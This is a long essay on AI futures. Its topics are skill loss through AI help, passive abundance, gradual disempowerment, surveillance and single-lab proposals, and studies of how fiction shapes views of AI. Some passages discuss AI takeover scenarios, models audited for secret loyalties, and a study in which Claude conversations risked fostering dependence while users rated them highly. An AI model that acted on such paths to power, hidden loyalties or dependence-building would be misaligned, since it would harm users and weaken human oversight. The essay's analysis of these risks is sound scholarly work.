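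How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use it. Those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, so they were probably more determined to begin with.

Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions, so the experiments measure willingness to make an effort after help disappears, among people whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a more worrying effect in a school. Pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it than pupils who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this harm.

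AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less likely to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the result may not apply to a system that is usually right, where following the advice might be sensible.

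*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports a version of Forster's repair problem among software students. One student used AI to build unfamiliar parts of a project, and the AI changed so many things at once that the student couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. Students in this position often turned to the AI again instead of trying to understand the code. Some were ashamed of relying on it. The evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, so it shows how a person can get stuck but not how often this happens.

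*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an automated method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Software work made up around 40% of use and carried little of this risk, which was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations Claude wrote personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The rates are low, and they measure potential rather than actual harm. But the ratings point to a risk in training models on user approval, because people may reward the behaviour that makes them dependent.

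### In defence of ease

Ease is one of the more popular hopes for AI in surveys, and people may be right to want it. Losing a skill is usually not a tragedy. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who predicts that writing will make people forgetful. Readers probably did become worse at memorising long poems, but they gained libraries. A skill is worth protecting if people will need it when the machine fails, or if using it is part of what they enjoy about life. Finding adenomas meets the first condition, while filling in tax forms probably meets neither.

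Comfort doesn't necessarily make people passive or miserable, either. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Other research found that Swedish winners cut back their work only modestly. However, lottery winners live among people who work, and they can go back to a job if they get bored, an option the passengers in *WALL-E* don't have.

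John Maynard Keynes expected all of society to face this choice. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people might work fifteen hours a week. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" at first, because people had learned to strive and not to enjoy themselves, but he thought they could learn to. He was roughly right about living standards, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. People used most of the new wealth to buy more things, so they may not become idle as soon as they can afford to.

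Iain M. Banks imagined an abundant society in detail in his Culture novels, which began in 1987. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run everything, and people study, throw parties, write music and play dangerous sports. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind what the point of his work is if the Mind could do it just as well. The Mind compares him to climbers who could have flown to a summit but chose to spend days climbing it, and who find picnickers at the top who came by air.

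This is a good answer to Huxley, and Banks answers Williamson by having the Minds let people risk their lives. He has less of an answer to Forster. No human in the Culture could repair or overpower a Mind, so people's freedom depends on the Minds' continuing goodwill.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would remain worth doing in a "solved world", where machines have removed the practical reason for almost everything, including leisure. A pill keeps people fit, so they needn't exercise, and a machine could choose their presents or teach their children better than they could. He replies that pleasure and rich experience would still be good, and that some activities are worthwhile in themselves. People can also adopt goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, and a robot can't do that for her. Other purposes come from ties between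 people, such as keeping a promise to a friend who wouldn't accept a substitute. Purposes that depend on real need, such as curing a disease, would disappear. Whether golf and friendship could replace them is a question of values, which experiments can't settle.

Many people feel that a life of machine-made contentment would be worthless, however pleasant. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested part of this intuition in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking people to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could leave for a real life they knew nothing about. About 46% chose to stay. Some of the distaste for an artificial life may therefore be a preference for whatever people already have. The same preference could keep the passengers of *WALL-E* in their chairs, so their contentment is weak evidence that they chose well.

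The defence of ease is strongest against the fear that pleasure will displace purpose, since people may reasonably disagree about how to spend a free life. It is much weaker against the fear of a system that people can't repair or leave. Even someone who values ease has good reason to want an off switch, because the comfort lasts only as long as the machine works.

### WALL-E in public argument

*WALL-E* has become the standard shorthand for this future, but its imagery carries a prejudice against fat people. In a 2008 Slate article, "Fat-E", Daniel Engber argued that the film's metaphor works only if viewers already believe that fat people are lazy and weak-willed. Andrew Stanton, the director, said that the passengers' bodies were the result of centuries in low gravity, but many viewers take them as a moral judgement. A 2025 HotAir opinion column, *We Need to Rethink AI*, describes the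 passengers as "obese, lazy blobs". The image is also a poor guide to the risk, because a student who can't check her own code, or an official who signs whatever a program recommends, may be physically fit. The film's chairs are a similarly poor symbol of dependence, because powered chairs make independence possible for many disabled people.

According to the same column, Elon Musk told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that AI would lead either to a future like *The Terminator* or to heaven on earth. The column adds that this heaven looks a lot like *WALL-E*.

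Musk and Netanyahu spoke at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, on 18 September 2023, according to All Israel News' *'2030 is when the merge happens,' OpenAI president tells Netanyahu* (2023). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Max Tegmark of MIT joined for the second part. In Rev's transcript, *AI Safety Panel*, Netanyahu raises the subject by recalling that Musk had once asked him what was wrong with living in paradise. Musk replies that the best case resembles heaven, with no need to work, no obligations and a cure for every illness. He presents this as one end of a range of possible outcomes. When Netanyahu asks whether he wants such a world, Musk says it would be a good future for many people, but that he might be frustrated and wonder what he was supposed to do.

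Nobody mentions *WALL-E* in either part of the conversation. In the earlier part, transcribed in Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*, Musk mentions *The Terminator*, but only to explain that the intelligence would be in data centres, not in the robot. The two futures are therefore the column's simplification.

In the panel discussion, Netanyahu said that people have always defined themselves through struggle, and retold the biblical story of a garden where nobody had to work. He suspected that heaven might be boring, but said he would "much rather have a boring heaven than an interesting hell". Brockman thought abundance might mean an inspiring personal teacher for everyone, which would build skills instead of eroding them. Tegmark was closer to Hendrycks, warning that companies, armies and even countries could hand control to machines to beat their rivals,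 and then find they could no longer decide their own future. Leisure was only a small part of the discussion, and Daniel (2023), in *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could 'cannibalize' more jobs than it creates*, reported that the panel spent more time on the risks.

In a 2026 essay for the technology site GeekWire, Armon Dadgar, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, used the film to criticise existing products. He describes a "WALL-E economy" of social media, food delivery, betting apps and AI companions, which sell convenience or vice and leave people lonelier, less healthy or in debt. He expects AI to make this worse by tailoring endless content to each user and working out when to offer gamblers a free bet to lure them back. He recommends cigarette-style regulation and more deliberate habits, such as inviting people to dinner and turning off notifications. He rejects a basic income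 paid for by taxes on AI companies as "bread and circuses".

Dadgar's evidence is uneven. He acknowledges that correlation is not causation but still blames phones for teenagers' poor mental health and the decline of friendship. The comparison with *WALL-E* is also loose. The film's passengers have everything provided, whereas a gambler who goes bankrupt through an app has lost money to a company that wanted him to keep playing. Limits on betting apps might protect him, but they wouldn't help passengers who can't walk or a captain who needs a way to switch off the autopilot.

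## How one scenario can lead to another, and where precautions conflict

In an October 1949 letter to George Orwell, reprinted in Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2025), Aldous Huxley praised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but doubted that rulers could go on using "the boot-on-the-face" indefinitely. He thought that within a generation they would find that conditioning infants and hypnotising people with the help of drugs worked better than clubs and prisons. He expected a felt need for "increased efficiency" to turn Orwell's nightmare into something closer to *Brave New World*.

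Huxley described how a surveillance scenario could become a passive-abundance one because rulers would find it more efficient. But in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien, the official who tortures Winston, says that the Party wants power for its own sake and exercises it by making people suffer, so a more efficient method without the suffering would defeat its purpose. Governments also never took up the hypnosis that Huxley predicted. Automatic transcription has since made surveillance cheap, which removes part of the saving he expected rulers to seek. Entertainment has also become cheap, so efficiency alone doesn't favour either method.

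In the foreword to *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American media critic Neil Postman wrote that Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. Citing Huxley, he added that Orwell's rulers control people by inflicting pain and Huxley's by inflicting pleasure. Each novel contains both methods, though Postman treated the two books as rival prophecies. Orwell's Party terrorises its own members and keeps the proles quiet with beer, a lottery and machine-composed songs. Huxley's World State exiles people who won't conform.

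Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested something close to Postman's question in *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019). They gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. As Huxley might have predicted, access alone did not lead the students to seek politically sensitive news. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their political attitudes changed. Their earlier lack of interest was apparently not fixed, and censorship may have helped to produce it.

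Pain and pleasure are ways of keeping power, but the four scenarios differ in more than how power is kept. The answers below describe each scenario in general, so they are less exact than they would be for a single story such as *The Terminator*.

| | Takeover | Surveillance | Mass automation | Passive abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | AI systems | A state or company | Owners of the machines, and the state that taxes them | People on paper, perhaps machines in practice |
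| What do people lose? | Control of their future, possibly their lives | Privacy and the freedom to dissent | Income, bargaining power or standing | Skill, purpose or self-government |
| Does anyone intend harm? | Not necessarily | Often | Rarely | No |
| How fast? | Anything from hours to decades | Years, faster after a crisis | Years to decades | Decades to generations |
| Do the victims consent? | No, though they may agree to each step | Some do, out of fear or for convenience | As customers more than as workers | Largely |

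Of the four scenarios, passive abundance has the most disputable entry for who holds power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment, taken from the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Skynet dominates the survivors of its war, but people in a passive-abundance scenario could be disenfranchised even while machines grant their every request.

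Intent is hard to judge under surveillance because the people who collect data may not be the ones who abuse it. The collector may mean no harm, but a government may later buy the data to find its critics. Consent to mass automation is divided because the same person may welcome cheap goods and lose a job to the machines that make them. People can also agree to each step without agreeing to the eventual outcome.

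### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes a future that fits none of the four columns exactly. It starts as mass automation and leaves people as powerless as a takeover would, although no machine seizes power.

The argument begins with the reasons institutions serve people. People give them instructions by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, since a state depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm depends on staff. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks strikes, or soldiers who refuse to shoot.

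Machines then become better or cheaper than people in nearly every role. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes pushes firms and states to replace their staff with machines, even if nobody wants power over anyone else.

As institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce costs it $40. If machines later do most of the work and wage taxes bring in only $4 of every $100, the same strike costs $2. Citizens can still vote, but they have few ways to put pressure on officials who ignore the result.

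Culture changes in a similar way. Until now, a society whose beliefs made its members unable to work or raise children would have been at a disadvantage. That check disappears when machines do the work. Machines may also produce most of the films, news and conversation that shape what people believe.

Losses in one area can make it harder to repair losses in another. Citizens might use the state to restrain companies, but companies can use their money to influence the state, and media made by AI can change what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route to absolute disempowerment in which widespread use of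 AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities. Relative disempowerment can also be an existential risk, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts it as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence alone doesn't qualify.

The closest real comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful people will stop investing in ordinary citizens once AI produces their wealth, as some rulers do when their wealth comes from oil. Some evidence supports the political half of this claim. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* found that 15 years after countries' oil output peaked, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. The effect came mainly from countries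 whose output peaked after 1980.

Norway is the usual counterexample. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that Norway's government has stayed highly accountable despite the oil money. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they come first. However, oil replaced only some of the state's revenue. The state also still needed its citizens as nurses, teachers and soldiers, and Kulveit's scenario removes that need too.

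*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments must tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, because their citizens receive a lot from the state but have little say in how it is run.

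### Would everyone lose?

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk at the research group Forethought, thinks some people would keep their power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, people could tax it.

Davidson expects extreme inequality rather than universal powerlessness, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. He can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control unless their AI was misaligned. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI does what people intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

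Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. That shift in power was partly violent, since Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove out another before later ones gave way. Kulveit's point about property is stronger, because a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments has nothing else to offer. The two futures would in any case feel much the same to anyone outside the few dozen.

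Davidson also expects people to notice a slow decline and correct it, with help from capable AI. That is plausible while voters and workers still have leverage, but less so if they agree there is a problem only after losing it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of slow decline leave out conflict. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and they assume the public only watches. He expects resistance, citing the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023. He also imagines a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry. He expects countries to diverge because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI.

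These omissions matter, but the examples also support Kulveit's argument. The British government defeated the Luddites with soldiers and hangings. The writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed scripts. People who expect to lose such leverage have a reason to negotiate terms early.

Laws could preserve those terms, but someone has to enforce the laws. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have no leverage, enforcement must come from either another AI that cares about them or a constraint inside the AI itself. Either way, the protection depends on alignment, so Davidson has good reason to put it at the centre of the problem.

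### Watching everyone to prevent a catastrophe

Some precautions against one scenario are steps towards another. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises 12 possible futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). In "1984", a surveillance state run by humans bans certain AI research, so nobody ever builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence's only goal is to stop anyone from building another, with as little interference as possible, but technological progress is permanently stunted.

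Nick Bostrom made the most careful case for surveillance of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb whatever the punishment, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, and the police would have to stop every one of them before they acted.

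In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes suspicious scenes to human officers. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world economic output. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

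Bostrom doesn't recommend building this. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and world government, but that other reasons may outweigh it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes his argument but accepts that it is limited in this way. Bostrom himself lists the dangers, including despots who are safe from rebellion and a world government that could make a bad ideology permanent. Watching citizens also wouldn't help if the threat came from states, which might launch first strikes against each other.

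If ordinary materials are enough to make a weapon, the police can't find the makers without watching everybody, so preventing attacks conflicts with avoiding mass surveillance. Governments can avoid this conflict by monitoring equipment when the danger requires rare equipment, as training the most capable AI models does at present. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised AI chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the developer's records.

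Such a system monitors data centres, not homes or conversations. But it would not detect misuse of a model already released. It would also fail if better methods let people train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, and governments would then face Bostrom's choice.

### Paying people without owning them

Income support can make people dependent, either because they become afraid to oppose whoever pays them or because they lose skill and purpose.

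The political scientist Lucan Way argues that autocracy becomes more likely when the state holds most of an economy's resources, according to Stanford University's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*. People who live on public salaries or benefits are afraid to join the opposition because they risk too much by doing so. His main example is Russia.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that might reduce this risk, because a payment that everyone receives gives officials less chance to punish individuals than a benefit they can award or refuse. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies would supply part of the money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking generous, though The Decoder quotes its admission that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of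 firms like OpenAI".

A government can still cut everyone's payment at once. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend. Accounts owned by individual citizens, or a constitutional right to the payment, would be harder to cut. Such designs can reduce people's dependence on the government but not eliminate it, because any government able to enforce property rights can also revoke them.

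Loss of purpose is easier to avoid. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. But the dividend is only one or two thousand dollars a year, so we can't tell from it what a full income would do. In Norway, a best-selling book by the economist Martin Bech Holte blames the country's oil fund for a lack of ambition. Ynetnews' *The hidden cost of prosperity* reports that other economists have criticised the book's facts and figures. A government worried about idleness could pay for education, care and voluntary work alongside a basic income, though some people would still choose to be idle.

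### One laboratory or many

Somebody will probably misuse a dangerous AI model if everyone can use it, but restricting it to one organisation gives that organisation power over everyone else.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Member states would jointly run one secure laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and would ban such work everywhere else. If MAGIC succeeded, it might produce what Tegmark calls an "Enslaved God", a confined superintelligence that creates enormous wealth and technology. Whether this was good or bad would depend on who controlled the superintelligence.

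Some concentration of power is unavoidable here, since the plan works by excluding everyone else. Its designers can still decide how many people must agree before anyone uses the system. For instance, they could require approval from several rival governments and give each its own inspectors. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend related safeguards for AI companies and governments, including training models to refuse to help with a coup and auditing them for secret loyalties (hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group). Such checks fail if the consortium's members collude, because nobody outside would have a comparable system to resist them with.

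Drago and Laine prefer to avoid a monopoly. They want to strengthen society's defences "without requiring centralizing control", spread AI that keeps ordinary people productive, and make institutions more democratic. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* supports all three aims but argues that elections are unlikely to adapt fast enough, and proposes adding permanent citizens' assemblies chosen by lot.

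This approach works best where defence is easy. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen every order, for example, which makes it harder to build a virus whichever AI model someone has consulted. It works less well where one successful attack in a thousand would be a catastrophe. Governments could restrict only the capabilities that other defences can't protect against, which would concentrate much less power than MAGIC. They would still need an authority to decide which capabilities to restrict, and a court or legislature able to overrule it.

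## How fiction changes what people imagine and expect

Voters and officials who weigh these precautions have never seen the futures they are trying to prevent, but most of them know the films. Fiction could affect their judgement in at least four ways:

- It can give people a narrative template, a familiar plot with set roles and turning points, for a future they would otherwise struggle to describe.
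- It can make some risks easier to recall. Someone thinking about the dangers of AI may remember Skynet before a faulty benefits program, whichever is more likely to affect them.
- It can change attitudes gradually over years of viewing, which communication researchers call cultivation.
- It can make a real risk sound fictional, so that people dismiss a warning because it resembles a film.

Fiction could change what people imagine about the future without changing what they expect, or the reverse. A person may describe a robot war in detail and be sure it will never happen. Another may expect to lose her job to software but have no picture of her life afterwards. A study that asks only for opinions would miss an effect on imagination.

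### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT came out. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad future and a good one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview asked what the student expected to happen.

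Students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, and about a third used a title in place of a description, such as "Like the Matrix!" Another student feared that machines would do everything and leave people at home all day, as in *WALL-E*. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The plots also reach people through jokes and conversation.

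Students found good futures much harder to imagine than bad ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap. They hoped for cures, better schools and safer countries, but most described them briefly and in general terms. The most common theme was ease, with robots that cook and wash up and houses that respond to spoken commands. These futures differed little from the present, whereas the bad ones often involved the collapse or reorganisation of whole societies. Only a few students found hopeful material in films, including *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, and some drew on the pleasant scenes before a film's trouble starts.

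The students were best at describing the futures they least expected. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed that the films exaggerate a real problem, and they put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. They considered a moderately good future with helpful robots more achievable.

A few students found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

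Students relied less on films in the second round of interviews. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In the first round, students often assumed that AI would not make real art in the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second. Using AI made the films seem exaggerated to some students and more plausible to others. Many still found it hard to imagine the future.

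Interviews like these can show which stories people draw on and how they use them, but not how common the pattern is among Hungarians in general. They also don't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because the two rounds involved different students and were separated by three years of news about AI. The questions may also have favoured the films, since a request to imagine a very negative future with robots is likely to bring *The Terminator* to mind.

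### Why are good futures hard to describe?

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories, but good futures may instead be hard for anyone to describe, including screenwriters. One student made the same point as the Royal Society report, that happy futures lack drama. If good futures are hard to describe, that might explain both the gloomy films and the students' short answers, and a few cheerful films might not help much.

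The interviews covered only AI and robots, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. If students found it equally hard to describe a good future for cities or medicine, films about AI could not be the main cause. Researchers could also give half of a group a detailed hopeful story and test whether that half then described good futures more fully than the rest.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of AI stories are missing. Chubb and colleagues want more realistic accounts of AI. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious utopias that people can argue over, and they recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The Future of Life Institute has run a contest for stories set in a plausible, positive 2045. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that such exercises rarely reach the wider public. They also warn that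 a future advertised as good for humanity may mainly suit technology companies and the rich.

### The words "killer robots"

Experiments are better than interviews at showing whether film images change opinions. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a useful test case because people who want to ban them call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse these opponents of using fears that come from films.

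Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study, which they describe on the politics site Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and compared reactions to the phrase "killer robots" with reactions to more neutral wording. They also asked which popular science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards, to test whether being reminded of the films changed people's answers, an effect called priming.

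Neither the label nor the priming had a significant effect on opinion in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called. When people in the 2018 study explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

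People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. This pattern appeared only among the most dedicated fans.

The link between viewing and opposition has several possible explanations, because researchers can't control which films people watch over a lifetime. The films may have made people wary, wary people may enjoy such films, or a third factor such as an interest in technology may lead to both. The effect of question order is stronger evidence, because fans who saw the film questions first should otherwise resemble those who saw them last. Remembering the films probably did affect their answers, which fits the idea that fiction makes some risks easier to recall, since fans have more stories to remember. But the order effect doesn't show that the films made fans opposed in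 the first place, and because it comes from one small group, it is more likely to be a fluke than a result from the whole sample.

Wording can matter more when it changes the substance of a question, because it can then give people a reason to change their minds, which the words "killer robots" do not. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva (2016). He found in his research that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

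In a thesis experiment at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found a similar result for AI in general. Some participants read a description of AI as a tool of progress, and others read one of AI as a Pandora's box of dangers that nobody can put back. Combining the two descriptions produced stronger positive emotions, but neither had any other noticeable effect on people's opinions. Yet when participants described AI in their own words, they drew on images of threatening computers and killer robots from films.

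### Do films make people wary, or do wary people choose them?

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. They asked whether entertainment media portray AI realistically and compared people who agreed with people who disagreed. The percentages below come from their published counts and leave out people with no opinion.

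| Belief | Thought portrayals realistic | Thought portrayals unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

People who trusted the films were more hopeful about AI and less likely to say that it could take jobs or watch people. The difference on takeover is small and could easily be due to chance, judging by these counts alone, though Nader and colleagues report it as significant. They also describe people who trusted the films as nearly four times more likely to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentages differ by less than a factor of three.

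Nader and colleagues suggest that people learn about different risks from films and the news, because films deal with uprisings and love affairs while the news deals with jobs and privacy. This is plausible, but people who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. People's beliefs about AI could also influence how they judge films. Someone who already thinks machines could take over has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. A survey that questions people once can't show which belief came first.

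Asking the same people twice is more informative. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Frequent viewers of science fiction did not become less supportive of AI by the autumn than occasional viewers who had started with similar attitudes, though they should have if science fiction turns people against AI. Viewing by itself predicted neither attitudes in March nor any change afterwards.

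Watching science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Frequent viewers who followed technology news became more supportive of AI, while those who often talked about technology became less so. On a scale from 0 to 4, the study's model predicted support of 1.77 for frequent viewers who regularly discussed technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI, made friendly machines more believable, while conversations focused on menacing ones. But they had no record of the conversations, and the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

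Six months is also a short time to look for an effect that might take years. Any influence of films people saw as children would already have affected their March answers. The viewing question covered the whole genre, so a fan of *Star Trek*, with its helpful android Data, counted the same as a fan of *The Terminator*.

### Stories that justify rebellion

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments, one with adults and two with students, in which participants were randomly assigned to groups. Some read passages and watched scenes from *The Hunger Games*, about young people who rise against a cruel government, while a control group had no story. The first experiment also included a group that saw *Divergent*, a similar story. Neither story is about AI.

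Participants then rated how far various actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The averages for the 550 people who had either *The Hunger Games* or no story were:

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
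| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people more willing to justify violence, but the average answer was still much closer to "never" than to "always". It did not reduce trust in politicians, although many critics of dystopian fiction would have expected it to.

Violent images alone don't explain the result. In the second experiment, another group watched violent scenes from a *Fast and Furious* film, which had no such effect. In the third, Jones and Paris showed some students a report about real protests in Thailand. Those students rated violent protest at 23, compared with 30 for students given *The Hunger Games*. But students given no story rated it at 25, and judging by that experiment alone, the difference between 25 and 30 could have been due to chance.

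Because participants were assigned at random, the story probably caused the overall change. The experiments measured opinions straight afterwards, so they don't show how long the change lasted or whether anyone would act on it. They are the best evidence here that a fictional plot can affect a political judgement. People changed their view of how rebels may justifiably respond to tyranny, which is closer to a narrative template than to a fear of any technology. Someone who saw an AI company as the tyrant in such a plot might judge sabotage more leniently, but Jones and Paris did not test that.

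### Humanlike words and alarming arguments

People often describe AI in words that suggest a mind, such as saying that language models "think". Critics worry that this misleads readers about what the systems can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of published articles. Most read about either language models or the systems that recommend products and videos. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions, one with humanlike wording and one without.

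The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. The result for the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike a standard significance test, this method can provide evidence that any effect is negligible.

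A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's impact on society became much more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). But they did not become more likely to think that AI would replace human work, and the evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive.

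The result shows that an alarming argument can change opinions within an hour, but not that an alarming film can, because these articles were not fiction. It is also weaker than the result on wording, because Hou and colleagues compared this group with its own earlier answers, and some people may have changed their answers after guessing what the study was about. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could account for part of the change in the answers.

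Film images may still strengthen an argument. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read text about AI alongside pictures. Support for AI was lowest among those who read about its dangers with pictures of villains such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about its benefits with pictures of friendly robots.

### How the interviews and experiments fit together

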